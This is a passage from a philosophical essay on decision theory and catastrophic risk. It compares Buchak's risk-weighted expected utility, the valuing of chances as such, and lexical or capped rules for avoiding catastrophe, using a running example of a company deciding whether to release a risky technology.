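|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.001 | 4.99 | 5 | 1 in 501 |
| p² | 0.002 | −0.015 | 2.5 | about 1 in 1,001 |
| 1 − √(1 − p) | 0.032 | −148 | 2.9 | about 1 in 251,000 |

The square-root function is less cautious than p² about the coin flip but far more cautious about Release. A person's choices about even gambles depend on r near 0.5, while her choices about rare catastrophes depend on r near 1, so her caution about the first doesn't determine her caution about the second. Someone inferring a company's risk function from its ordinary business decisions would therefore learn little about how the company should treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, given its own attitude to risk.

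But the square-root function gives a similar weight to any rare worst outcome, however mild. A person using it would give up almost half a unit of utility to avoid a 0.001 chance of losing 15 units. A one-in-ten-million chance of being run over would get a weight of about 1 in 3,200, which would make it hard to justify crossing a road for $10.

Armendt objects to the theory's requirement that one risk function serve for all stakes. He compares a gamble between +10 and −10 units of utility with a gamble between plus and minus one billion, where the bad outcome is something like slow death by torture. If the probabilities are the same, Buchak's rule requires the same weights in both gambles. Because the stakes are already measured in utility, the shape of the utility function can't explain any extra caution. Armendt asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second gamble.

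According to Armendt, Buchak answers that gambles in different domains might not be comparable if each domain had its own risk function. Armendt doubts that comparability alone requires a single function, or that different degrees of caution in different domains would amount to different norms. Someone who thinks catastrophe calls for special caution because it is so bad, not because it is rare, will find his question hard to dismiss.

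A continuous risk function also cannot make a chance of catastrophe unacceptable whatever the gain. As the chance of catastrophe shrinks towards zero, r(1 − e) approaches 1 and the weight on the catastrophe approaches 0, so for any given gain, some small enough chance is worth running. A function that jumps at certainty can make every chance unacceptable for some gains. If r(p) is 0.99p for every p below 1, the catastrophe gets a weight above 0.01 however small its chance, and Release always loses to Hold. But if the gain were 60 instead of 10, a small enough chance would be worth running.

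The classic maximin rule excludes every such trade by ranking gambles by their worst outcomes alone, which corresponds to setting r(p) to 0 for every p below 1. But it treats two gambles with the same minimum as equally good, even if one offers far better prospects otherwise. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) avoids that result by letting the weights go to infinity, as −log(1 − p) does, instead of stopping at 1. The gamble with the better minimum then always ranks higher, but the other outcomes still count when the minimums are equal.

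Easwaran notes that no strictly increasing risk function between 0 and 1 can do this. His version keeps most of Buchak's axioms but violates two that prevent any outcome from having infinite weight. It also isn't specific to catastrophe. A person who follows it will prefer a sure 0.01 to the coin flip between 10 and 0, because its minimum is higher.

### One gamble or a whole life

Thoma and Weisberg argue that Buchak's rule has trouble even with the Allais choices when we apply it as she intends. Expected utility theory gives a gamble the same value whether we list its outcomes finely or lump them together, provided that each lump has the right average, but in Buchak's theory the grouping matters. For example, with r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9. If we first combine the two lower outcomes into one and give it their risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble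 is worth only 4/9.

Buchak therefore says that her rule applies to final outcomes, whose value to the person doesn't depend on any further facts about the world. But a person who receives $1 million may still fall ill or lose it all in a lawsuit. So even the safe option in the Allais choices is a gamble over how the rest of that person's life will go.

Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where $1 million adds 1. This is cautious, since it leaves the person more than 99.9999% confident that life without the million will turn out worse than she would expect life with it to be. With r(p) = p², A is now worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so the safe million is no longer preferred. C still beats D, and the rule ranks all four gambles as expected utility theory does.

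They then tried other functions of the form p^x. At a standard deviation of 0.2, no exponent they tested restored the Allais preferences. At 0.19, the exponent had to lie between 2.5 and 2.6. At 0.1, a wider range of exponents worked, but the person then had to be almost perfectly certain that bad luck would never outweigh the value of the million. Yet the Allais preferences are very common, so they are unlikely to depend on such a precise attitude to risk. Even p² is fairly extreme. Someone with this function who values every dollar equally would reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

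One reply is that people may decide for themselves how much detail matters, and most see the million as simply a million. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the rule's advice would then change with how people frame a choice. Another reply is that money brings security, so the curves should be narrower for the larger prizes. They tried this with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and B still came out slightly ahead of A. Some other combinations did give the Allais preferences, but for the wrong reason, since people choose A because they are certain to get $1 million, not because it will steady their later lives. They concede that risk functions of other shapes, or better models of a life, might do better.

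Briggs has raised the related worry that people who follow Buchak's rule lose "a valuable tool for simplifying their decision problems", as Buchak puts it in her reply, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. She rejects the argument against her theory but accepts that the theory has some drawbacks.

Taking a wider view can change the company's choice too. With r(p) = p², Hold beat Release by only 0.015. Suppose the company's other fortunes follow the same bell curve whatever it does, independently of the release. If the standard deviation is above about 13, not much more than the 10 the company hopes to gain, the same risk function favours Release, because Hold no longer guarantees anything and so loses some of its appeal.

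The square-root function is less sensitive to these ordinary ups and downs, but it is sensitive to other catastrophes. Suppose there is already an independent 0.01 chance of an equally bad catastrophe, and that two catastrophes would be no worse than one. The company still prefers Hold, but by about 15 instead of 148, because the first small chance of catastrophe carries far more weight than an increase in an existing one. The company would therefore worry less about its own technology because the world was already dangerous, which is an odd reason to worry less.

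Thoma and Weisberg also report Buchak's observation that, on plausible assumptions, her rule and expected utility theory recommend nearly the same choices over a whole life. If they agree because many ordinary gambles average out, there is little reason to expect the same agreement when one of the gambles could end in a catastrophe that outweighs all the others.

### Sequences of choices

Giving up independence can also make a person's plans unstable. In the regulator's coin toss, suppose that a sale on heads would be worth 10 to the company. With r(p) = p², the company values a plan to release on tails at about 4.99 and a plan to hold at 2.5, so before the toss it plans to release. But once the coin has landed tails, Release is worth −0.015 and Hold is worth 0, so it holds instead.

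Ahmed, in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, thinks such preferences are obviously irrational. He argues that if you prefer one lottery ticket to another, you should also prefer a coin toss that gives you the first ticket on heads to one that gives you the second on heads, when both give the same prize on tails. The general principle is that if you would prefer one act to another whichever of several events you learned had happened, you should prefer it now. Buchak rejects this principle and accepts only the weaker requirement that an act is better if it does at least as well in every fully specified state of the world and better in some. Release doesn't meet that condition, because in some states it ends in catastrophe and Hold doesn't.

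The instability can also cost money. In the Allais case, A and B differ only if an event of probability 0.11 occurs. Given that event, A still pays $1 million, while B has a 10 in 11 chance of paying $5 million. A person with r(p) = p² and the utilities above prefers A at the outset, but if she learned that the event had occurred, she would switch to B, then worth about 1.65 to her. If someone is about to tell her whether it has occurred, she will pay $1 not to hear, so that she doesn't switch, and then take A. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A at the outset will still prefer it after hearing the news, so he takes A without paying and ends up $1 better off than she does.

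Buchak replies that the person who pays isn't doing worse than she could have. She knows she would choose B after hearing the news, so she never had the option of hearing it and then taking A. Ahmed objects that foreseeing a choice doesn't make the alternative unavailable. She could take A after hearing the news, and the only thing that stops her is that she won't want to.

Buchak also defends the wish not to know. Learning that the event has occurred raises the person's confidence that B will pay $5 million, but in the one case in a hundred where B pays nothing, this true information leads her to ruin. The information isn't worth this risk from her earlier point of view but is from her later one, and Buchak thinks that neither point of view is better. Ahmed finds this very strange, because the person knows in advance that whatever she learns, she won't regret having learned it.

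A person could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Ahmed notes that many philosophers doubt that people can generally do this, but a company may be able to bind itself by contract. The regulator, however, would have to commit in advance to a release that it will later think too risky.

As Ahmed acknowledges, the argument counts against anyone who thinks the Allais preferences are rational, not only against Buchak. It shows that these preferences can lead someone to pay to avoid information. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the information is about. Paying $1 to avoid news about a lottery may seem harmless, but a rule that can make a company pay to remain ignorant before a dangerous release is harder to accept.

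### Redescribing the outcomes

Pettigrew proposes a way to keep both Buchak's preferences and the averaging formula. In *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), he accepts her axioms for preferences but rejects the way she combines probabilities, utilities and attitudes to risk. He wants to combine them as expected utility theory does, so he redescribes the outcomes to make this work. His reason, which he repeats in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), is that if a person departs from expected utility, her preferences among acts no longer match her estimates of their value.

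In the Allais case, getting nothing after turning down a sure million could be a worse outcome than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. With the utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A has a higher expected utility than B only if the utility of getting nothing after turning down the sure million is below −9. That is a large penalty for disappointment, though a smaller one would be enough if going from $1 million to $5 million added less utility.

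The same method works for Release. For example, we can subtract about 5.005 from the utility of each of its outcomes to reflect how bad it is to have run the risk. Success is then worth about 4.995 and catastrophe about −5,005. The expected utility is −0.015, the same value that Buchak's rule gives with r(p) = p², so Hold is better by the same small margin.

The danger is that redescription can make any preferences count as rational. If an outcome may include the act that led to it, we can always find utilities that rank the acts in the order someone happens to choose. Pettigrew avoids this by keeping Buchak's axioms as limits on which preferences are rational, but his version changes what a utility is. We usually measure how good an outcome is by asking which gambles a person would trade for a guarantee of it. Nobody can guarantee the company a success that includes having run a 0.001 risk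 of catastrophe, because a guarantee would remove that risk.

Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin raise a different objection, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports. They think redescription is "theoretically insulated" from models that decision theorists have designed for particular departures from expected utility, such as those that let people care about regret. A defender of the axioms only adds the attitude to the outcomes instead of building a theory of it. Schwarz answers that there was never a good reason to describe outcomes only by the material goods people receive. On his view, someone who includes politeness or regret in an outcome isn't redescribing anything, because the shorter description left out something the person cared about.

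Schwarz's answer is convincing for regret, which is a feeling, but less clearly right for Bob, who didn't say how he would feel if he took the coin flip and lost. He might care only about money and still want to be sure of getting some. Buchak maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that expected utility theory can't capture preferences like his.

If Pettigrew is right, the company's caution comes from something it values or dislikes about the act's possible results, and we can ask whether running a risk is really bad in itself. If Buchak is right, the company can value a success at exactly 10 however it came about and still be cautious. Like Pettigrew, Stefánsson and Bradley want to do without a separate risk function, but they would let people value the chances themselves.

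## Valuing chances as such

Buchak describes a rational person by her beliefs, her desires and her attitude to risk. Stefánsson and Bradley think beliefs and desires are enough, because an attitude to risk is a desire about chances. In their theory, a person assigns utilities to ordinary outcomes and also to propositions about objective probabilities, such as "this release has a 0.001 chance of ending in catastrophe".

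Their main example is Ann, an experienced mountaineer. Ann doesn't want to die or get hurt, but a climb with no danger is worth little to her. Too much danger makes a climb foolish, so she looks for a moderate amount. They also describe a man whose father plans to give a spare watch to the man's sibling. The man has no use for the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it.

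Both people value a chance of something they don't want. Stefánsson and Bradley think Ann values excitement and the respect of other climbers because of the danger involved, so they reject the reply that danger is only a means to these. She would care much less for a simulated climb, even if it were just as exciting, and she values respect only if she has earned it by facing real danger. For the man, having a chance at the watch is part of what it means for his father to treat him equally.

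Ann likes some danger, though, whereas a cautious company wants less of it. To cover ordinary caution, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, start from the idea that people try to make their beliefs fit the world but try to make the world fit their desires. Someone who would rather have $5 than an even chance of $10 turns down gambles and hedges the ones she already has. She is arranging the world to suit her attitude to risk, so they count that attitude as a desire. Buchak accepts the contrast between beliefs and desires, but she thinks the risk function measures how a person structures the pursuit of her aims, not a desire for more or less risk.

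Someone who maximises her average winnings may desire a high average, or she may only be arranging her bets to suit herself. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so we needn't credit her with the desire. A better reason for Stefánsson and Bradley's view is that a person's caution can vary with what is at stake. In their example, a professional gambler cares only about his average winnings in the casino but is extremely careful with his health. If attitudes to risk are desires about particular chances, we have no reason to expect his attitude to risking money to match his attitude to risking his health. Armendt's complaint that Buchak uses one risk function for all stakes then doesn't apply to their view.

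### From chance neutrality to linearity

Stefánsson and Bradley build on a version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Jeffrey assigns utilities, which he calls desirabilities, to propositions. If a proposition A can come true in several mutually exclusive ways, A₁ to Aₙ, its desirability is

$$V(A) = \sum_{i} P(A_i \mid A)\,V(A_i)$$

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the person's degree of belief in Aᵢ, given A. If A is "the company releases", this gives 9.99 − 5 = 4.99, as before.

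In the extended theory, each possibility includes the chances as well as what happens. A success that came with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe is a different possibility from the same success without that chance, and the company may value it less. If it values the risky success at 5 instead of 10, Jeffrey's formula, which is unchanged, gives Release a value of 0.999 × 5 − 5 = −0.005, so Hold is better.

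Chance neutrality forbids this. Let L be the proposition that the outcomes A₁ to Aₙ have chances α₁ to αₙ. Chance neutrality requires that, for every outcome,

$$V(A_i \text{ and } L) = V(A_i)$$

On this view, a woman who has won a lottery has no further reason to be pleased when she learns that her chance was one in ten billion. The Principal Principle, which tells people to match their degrees of belief to the chances they know, requires that P(Aᵢ | L) = αᵢ. The proof that the two together entail linearity takes three lines:

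$$V(L) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid L)\,V(A_i \text{ and } L)$$

$$= \sum_i \alpha_i\,V(A_i \text{ and } L)$$

$$= \sum_i \alpha_i\,V(A_i)$$

The first line is Jeffrey's formula, the second uses the Principal Principle and the third uses chance neutrality. The last line is the averaging rule of expected utility theory, with chances as the weights, so it implies linearity. If rationality required both the Principal Principle and chance neutrality, it would require linearity too. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that it requires the Principal Principle but not linearity, and conclude that it doesn't require chance neutrality.

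They deal with two complications. First, a chance can matter as evidence, even to someone who doesn't value chances in themselves. For example, a patient who learns that her disease is very rare may infer that nobody has developed a treatment. They therefore restate chance neutrality for complete descriptions of everything that happens, which leave nothing for the chance to be evidence of, and the same proof still works. Second, on some theories of chance, including Lewis's own, the chances depend on the whole course of events, so a set of chances may allow some chance of a future that would make those chances wrong. Lewis revised his principle to avoid the resulting contradiction, and the proof also works with the revised version.

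One argument for the Principal Principle uses the example of someone who wants $100 and knows that one free lottery offers a 0.3 chance of winning it and another a 0.2 chance. If her degrees of belief that she would win are reversed, 0.2 for the first and 0.3 for the second, she will choose the worse lottery. Her choice violates stochastic dominance, the principle that you should not prefer one gamble to another if, for every level of success, the other gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level.

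### Whether rationality requires linearity

The premise that rationality permits violations of linearity is harder to establish. Suppose two people are dying of cancer, and treating both would be exactly twice as good as treating one. Linearity then implies that treating one for certain is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of treating both and a 50% chance of treating neither. Some people would rather be sure of saving someone, while others think fairness favours the gamble. Stefánsson and Bradley admit that this example won't persuade anyone who denies that we can know how good outcomes are before we consider gambles over them.

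They put more weight on Rabin's theorem. Armendt doubted that people would keep refusing small favourable bets if they were much richer, so they add a version that assumes less. Suppose a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $300,000. Suppose also that each extra dollar adds no more utility for her than the one before. Linearity then requires her to refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion when she has $290,000.

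Smaller sums make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose someone always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Given linearity, she must value the eleventh extra dollar at no more than 10/11 of the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. She would also refuse the bet if she were $21 richer, so the thirty-second extra dollar is worth at most 10/11 of the eleventh. The two-hundredth is therefore worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 0.39, of the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. The value of extra money falls so fast that no prize could make up for an even chance of losing $145.

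A defender of linearity can accept the theorem and say that refusing the small bets was the mistake. Stefánsson and Bradley claim only that such caution is common and that most people see nothing irrational in it, not that it is always rational. If someone would stop refusing the small bets on learning what those refusals commit her to, the argument gives her no reason to reject linearity.

### What it is worth to eliminate a danger

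Let D be the badness of a catastrophe compared with an outcome worth 0. Under linearity, a chance q of catastrophe has a disvalue of Dq. Someone who values chances in themselves might instead give it a disvalue of D√q, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Value under linearity | Value if the disvalue is D√q |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.51 to 0.50 | 0.01D | about 0.007D |
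| From 0.01 to 0 | 0.01D | 0.1D |
| From 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.25D | about 0.21D |
| From 0.05 to 0 | 0.05D | about 0.22D |

On a linear view, eliminating a danger altogether has no extra value. With the square root, removing the last 0.01 is worth about 14 times as much as cutting the chance from 0.51 to 0.50. It is also slightly better to eliminate a 0.05 chance than to halve a 0.50 chance, although halving the larger one prevents five times as many catastrophes on average. Someone who likes the second row of the table has to consider whether she can also accept the last two.

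In the company's choice, the square root gives the catastrophe a disvalue of 5,000 × √0.001, or about 158, so Release is worth about −148. Buchak's rule gives the same value with the risk function 1 − √(1 − p). But with Jeffrey's formula, the company can still use the ordinary average for everything else, and so take the coin flip between 10 and 0 over the sure 4. The formula covers both choices, so the company doesn't need a second rule for catastrophe.

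Kahneman and Tversky published a life-and-death version of this question in 1979 and credited it to Richard Zeckhauser. You have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. How much would you pay to remove both bullets if there are two, and how much to remove one if there are four? Most people would pay more to remove both and be safe.

If money is no use to you once you are dead, expected utility theory requires the same maximum payment in both cases. Let D be the difference in utility between survival and death. Removing the only two bullets cuts the chance of death by 1/3, which is worth D/3, and you will certainly be alive to miss the money. Removing one of four bullets cuts the chance by 1/6, which is worth D/6, but you then have only a 1/2 chance of being alive to miss the money. In both cases, you should therefore pay up to the amount whose loss would lower a survivor's utility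 by D/3.

With the square root, removing the two bullets is worth about 0.58D and removing one of four bullets is worth about 0.11D. If the payment still counts in proportion to your chance of surviving, you should accept a loss of up to 0.58D in the first case and only 0.22D in the second, which matches the common answer.

In *Another Rationality Test* (The Big Questions, 2011), the economist Steven Landsburg argues for paying the same in both cases. He admits that he failed the test himself, and mostly concludes that people don't always make good decisions. Expected utility theory can also explain the common answer if people care about the money they leave behind. The payment then matters just as much to them whether they live or die, so removing one of four bullets is worth only half as much to them. The case is evidence against linearity only if people would still pay more for safety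 if they ignored their heirs.

### A danger that never materialised

Stefánsson and Bradley imagine a driver who gets home and finds that one wheel is so loose that it could easily have come off on the motorway. On the orthodox view, the risk was not bad at all once the journey had ended safely. Many people would disagree, but they may be responding to the driver's fright or to the evidence that the car needs a better mechanic. The example supports valuing chances as such only if the danger still seems bad without the fright or any lesson for the future.

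How bad a narrow escape must be depends on the person's attitude to the chance of catastrophe. Jeffrey's formula makes the value of a gamble the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −D and a person values a 0.01 chance of it at −0.1D. The catastrophe contributes only −0.01D to the average, so the safe outcome must be worth about −0.091D. For a driver who had a 1 in 100 chance of dying, getting home safely would then be about one eleventh as bad as death, which is very hard to believe.

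The extra badness could instead belong to the catastrophe itself. Stefánsson and Bradley report that many people would find it worse to learn that they have a lethal disease that strikes one in a billion than to learn only that they have a lethal disease. But if a safe escape is worth 0, a catastrophe that had a 0.01 chance must be worth −10D to give the same total, and few people would think a disaster ten times as bad because it had been unlikely.

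More modest attitudes avoid these results. To have reason to hold back, the company needs to value success only about 5 units less because of the danger it ran. That is half of what it hoped to gain, but a thousandth of the badness of the catastrophe. So a dislike of exposing people to danger can make it reasonable to hold back, but it is much harder to justify the very large bonus for eliminating small dangers in this way.

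Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2021), in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, show how to separate the value of the chances from the value of what they might lead to. With the zero point set so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, they write

$$V(L) = \sum_i \alpha_i V(A_i) + \sum_i \alpha_i \big[V(A_i \text{ and } L) - V(A_i)\big]$$

The first sum is the prospect's instrumental value, the only value it can have if linearity holds. The second is its intrinsic value. Each term in square brackets shows how much better or worse an outcome is because of the chances that came with it. These terms can differ from outcome to outcome, since someone may enjoy winning against the odds and mind losing when the odds were poor.

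They prove that, if a person satisfies the Principal Principle, her preferences settle whether a prospect's intrinsic value is positive, negative or zero, except in special cases where every outcome is exactly as welcome as the gamble itself. So the sign doesn't depend on how we choose to measure utility. They also prove a restriction. If exactly one of several prospects L₁ to Lₘ must obtain, and I(Lⱼ) is the intrinsic value of Lⱼ, then

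$$\sum_j P(L_j)\,I(L_j) = 0$$

So if some of the prospects are intrinsically bad, others must be intrinsically good. Suppose the company is 10% confident that its technology carries a 0.01 chance of catastrophe and 90% confident that it carries none, and that success with the danger is 10 units worse than success without it. The dangerous prospect then has an intrinsic value of about −8.9 and the safe one about +1. If the company is instead 90% confident that the danger exists and 10% confident that it doesn't, the values are about −1 and +9.

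The values have changed, though the danger is no less serious, because the formula compares each success with the average success the company expects, and that average already reflects any danger the company expects. If the company were certain of the danger, the danger's intrinsic value would be 0 and the company would satisfy chance neutrality automatically. This makes it difficult to read the formula as measuring how bad a past danger was in itself. But the gap between the two prospects stays at about 10 units, so the company can still use the theory to compare them.

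### When the probability is only a degree of belief

Stefánsson and Bradley reject linearity only for chances. A person who doesn't know the chances still averages over the possibilities in the ordinary way, weighting them by her degrees of belief. They use this to explain a common dislike of unknown chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

*What Is Risk Aversion?* gives an example with two coins, one that you know is fair and another that has either two heads or two tails. You are equally confident of heads with each, but most people would pay more for a bet on the fair coin. If a bet pays $10 on heads, the fair coin is sure to give you a half chance of the money, while the other coin gives you either no chance or certainty. The bet on the fair coin is better if going from no chance to a half chance is worth more to you than going from a half chance to certainty. Bradley (2015)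 argues that this attitude is compatible with the standard treatment of degrees of belief. Buchak's rule gives both bets the same value, although she may not consider this a fault.

The square root has the opposite effect. A technology with a 0.001 objective chance of catastrophe has a disvalue of about 0.032D. Suppose instead that the company is 0.001 confident that the technology has a hidden flaw that is bound to cause a catastrophe, and otherwise thinks it is completely safe. The disvalue is then only 0.001D. The company would be about 32 times less worried because it didn't know which kind of technology it had.

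Stefánsson and Bradley point out a similar problem for cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive theory of choice in which chances gain value steeply close to certainty. If people average over their degrees of belief in the ordinary way, the theory implies that they prefer unknown chances to known ones at high probabilities, and there is little evidence that they do. Stefánsson and Bradley instead explain the Allais choices by proposing that extra chances of a prize become less valuable as the chance rises, but that extra money loses value too, and at high chances loses it faster than the extra chances do. People pay a lot for the last bit of certainty partly because the money they give up matters less to them.

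This explanation can't also give special value to eliminating the chance of catastrophe. In this theory, a person who dislikes not knowing that chance, however high or low it might be, must value each further gain in the chance of safety less than the one before. So she must value a cut in the chance of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0 less than a cut from 0.51 to 0.50.

Whether a new technology's danger counts as a chance depends on what chances are. Stefánsson and Bradley allow several interpretations, provided that chances guide belief as the Principal Principle requires. If a chance can be the probability that the best available evidence supports, the company's 0.001 might count as one. If a flaw is simply present or absent and the 0.001 reflects only the company's ignorance, the theory's recommendation is the same as expected utility theory's, unless the company also values something else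 about the risk.

### How much the theory permits

Stefánsson and Bradley think that rationality is a matter of consistency, and that chance neutrality goes beyond consistency by restricting what a person may value. Their theory doesn't require a particular attitude to chances. It would allow a company to prefer a release because it might end in catastrophe, much as Ann prefers a dangerous climb. They could condemn the company's values but couldn't call the company irrational. This problem isn't new, since expected utility theory already allows people to have terrible aims. But letting people value chances themselves makes it harder to show from someone's choices that she is inconsistent.

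Pettigrew faced the same danger when he redescribed outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley try to limit it by adding only objective probabilities to the outcomes, rather than any feature that would make someone's choices fit the theory. But Wakker shows that giving gambling a utility of its own almost unavoidably violates transitivity or stochastic dominance. For instance, someone who subtracts 5 units from the value of every gamble will prefer a sure 10 to a gamble that pays either 10 or 11.

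When a critic says that Ann violates stochastic dominance by preferring a climb that might fail, Stefánsson and Bradley reply that the chances are part of what she cares about. Likewise, 10 from a gamble and a sure 10 are different outcomes, and the gambler may think the first is worse. This reply saves stochastic dominance, but the principle then rules out much less.

Using the square root of the chance can also violate dominance. Suppose a 0.01 chance of catastrophe is divided among ten slightly different disasters, each with a chance of 0.001. Applying the square root to each chance and adding the results gives about 0.32D instead of 0.1D. The company would therefore count the ten disasters as worse than the original catastrophe even if each were a little milder. It can avoid this by applying the square root to the total chance of any catastrophe, but then it again has to decide exactly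 what counts as a catastrophe.

A person who values chances must also say at what time they matter, because chances change. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that she can reject chance neutrality without rejecting independence, but someone with the square-root attitude rejects both. Suppose success were worth 200 to the company instead of 10. If the regulator's coin has already landed tails, Release is worth about 42 and the company releases. Before the toss, a plan to release on tails carries a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe and is about 12 units worse than a plan to hold. So the company plans to hold, then changes its mind if the coin lands tails.

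Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that similar worries apply to preferences for fairness. After his sibling wins the watch in the coin toss, the man might want another toss, unless he accepts that having had a chance was enough. The company could similarly stick to its plan by counting the danger as it stood before the regulator's toss, but if the coin landed tails, the people exposed to the technology would still face a 0.001 chance.

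However a company settles these questions, it will still accept a chance of catastrophe for a large enough gain if it assigns that chance a finite disvalue. With the square root, it should accept the 0.001 chance of catastrophe whenever success is worth more than about 158.

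## Refusing to trade catastrophe against ordinary gains

Some people think that no ordinary gain could justify even the smallest chance of human extinction. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this view, and neither does Buchak's rule if the risk function is continuous. Anyone who holds this view has to deny continuity for catastrophe. In the company's case, any chance of catastrophe would then make a gamble between success and catastrophe worse than Hold, so no such gamble would be exactly as good as Hold.

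### One death and everyone's death

Continuity doesn't determine how small the risk of extinction must be before we should start Stefánsson's project to raise global GDP by 0.1%. If extinction is a trillion times as bad as the extra GDP is good, the risk must be below about one in a trillion. Nobody could show that any real project is that safe, so a person can accept continuity and still refuse every real project of this kind.

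He defended the axiom by pointing out that people cross the road to pick up a $10 bill. Suppose a woman does this when the risk that a car will kill her is one in ten million. If she takes that risk knowingly, she treats her death as at most about ten million times as bad as going without the $10, which is a lot but not infinite. The reply works against her if she claims that nothing could make up for a risk to her life. But she may have crossed without thinking about the risk.

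Even if she did weigh it, her own death is very different from extinction, because other people would live on, and so might much of what she cared about. A defender of continuity can try to argue from one death to extinction by adding deaths one at a time. Societies accept small risks of a single death for ordinary gains, as when they build roads. If two deaths are only finitely worse than one, three only finitely worse than two, and so on up to eight billion, then eight billion deaths are only finitely worse than one. So anyone who accepts ordinary trade-offs for one death but not for extinction must say which additional death makes the outcome infinitely worse.

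She could say that the last death makes the infinite difference, because it ends humanity as well as a life. But counting the future people who would never exist can't make the difference infinite, since Broome assumes a finite species on a finite planet, so the number of people lost would be finite. She has to say that humanity's survival is a different kind of good from anything that GDP can buy, and that no amount of those other goods makes up for a risk to humanity's survival. That view is coherent, and what people do for $10 is very little evidence for or against it.

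Many people would refuse a lottery that paid $10 but had a tiny chance of killing them. Defenders of continuity answer that crossing the road is the same gamble. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Smith rejects this comparison even for a single death. He objects that the two gambles look the same only to someone who already accepts expected utility theory, so the argument is circular. He thinks they differ because a careful pedestrian's death means something has gone wrong that needs explaining, whereas drawing the fatal ticket in a lottery needs no special explanation.

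### Putting the chance of catastrophe first

The simplest rule that violates continuity ranks acts by their chance of catastrophe, lowest first, and uses expected utility only to break ties. This gives avoiding catastrophe lexical priority over everything else. Hold has no chance of catastrophe and Release has a 0.001 chance, so under this rule the company chooses Hold. It would still choose Hold if the technology cured every known disease and Release had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe.

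But exact ties are very rare. Suppose the company finds a second way to release the technology, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.000999999 but loses the whole gain of 10. If those were its only two options, the rule would require the second. Expected utility theory values that cut at about 0.000005 units. Nobody can estimate the danger of a new technology to nine decimal places, so the company would give up the whole gain for a difference that is probably an error in its own figures.

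The same would happen in all its other decisions. A company with this rule couldn't pay for staff lunches if the money would buy one more safety test with any chance of finding a fault. The rule could also require the company to release a new technology. If holding back carried a 0.0010001 chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the technology would help to stop a pandemic, the company would have to release it, even if a successful release left everyone much poorer.

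A natural repair is to treat chances as tied when they are close, say within one in a million of each other. But this makes preferences intransitive. Suppose three acts have gains of 0, 5 and 10, and chances of catastrophe of 0, 0.8 in a million and 1.6 in a million. The second act ties with the first on safety and beats it on expected utility, and the third beats the second in the same way. Yet the first beats the third on safety. Sorting chances into fixed bands and treating all chances within a band as equal restores transitivity, but then a tiny difference in chance outweighs any ordinary gain if it crosses the edge of a band.

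### Capping the chance

A cap uses only one such edge. The company rejects any act whose chance of catastrophe is above, say, 1 in 10,000, and maximises expected utility among the remaining acts. Release has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the company must hold. If more safety work reduced the chance to 9 in 100,000, Release would fall under the cap with an expected utility of about 9.55, and the company would go ahead.

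This rule lets ordinary goods count in most decisions, which the first rule didn't. It also violates continuity, because no chance of catastrophe makes Release and Hold equally good. At 1 in 10,000, Release is worth about 9.5 and is clearly better than Hold, but at any higher chance it is forbidden. The cap changes the company's choice only because it is stricter than 1 in 501, the chance above which Release has lower expected utility than Hold.

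The jump at the cap is hard to defend. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.00011 instead of 0.00009, the expected utility of Release falls by only about 0.1, to 9.45, but the company loses that 9.45 too because it can no longer choose Release. An engineer could decide whether the product goes on sale by slightly changing one estimate. The company could replace the jump with a penalty that grows gradually as the chance rises, but a large enough gain would then outweigh the penalty, and the company would again be trading catastrophe against ordinary gains.

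The cap also makes plans unstable. Suppose a release has a 0.00011 chance of causing catastrophe, and the regulator is about to toss the coin that may take the decision out of the company's hands. A plan to release on tails has a 0.000055 chance of ending in catastrophe, which falls under the cap, so the company adopts it. If the coin lands tails, the chance is back to 0.00011 and the company must not release. Stefánsson reports Peterson's proof that aversion to catastrophe, defined by a threshold on utility, violates principles weaker than those of expected utility theory.

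Sometimes every option breaks the cap. Suppose that holding back has a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe and releasing still has a 0.001 chance. Both are forbidden, but the company has to do one or the other. It will hold if it falls back on choosing the lower chance of catastrophe, but release if it falls back on expected utility, because Release is worth 4.99 and Hold is now worth −2.5. Falling back on expected utility therefore removes the cap's protection when all the options are dangerous. The company could instead cap how much an act raises the chance of catastrophe above the lowest available. Release adds 0.0005, five times the limit, so the company would hold. But small increases can still add up over many decisions.

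### Chichilnisky's two-part criterion

Chichilnisky adds a second term to expected utility instead of limiting the chance of catastrophe. She argues that we need this term because the standard theory underestimates rare events. Her practical evidence includes a prediction by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which she notes was highly contested, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cost about 2% of economic value. By a similar calculation, losing all the irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would lower its GDP by at most 2.5%. These figures do seem far too low, but the fault may lie in using GDP to measure the harm rather than in expected utility, because people with nothing to eat would lose much more than 2.5% of what they cared about.

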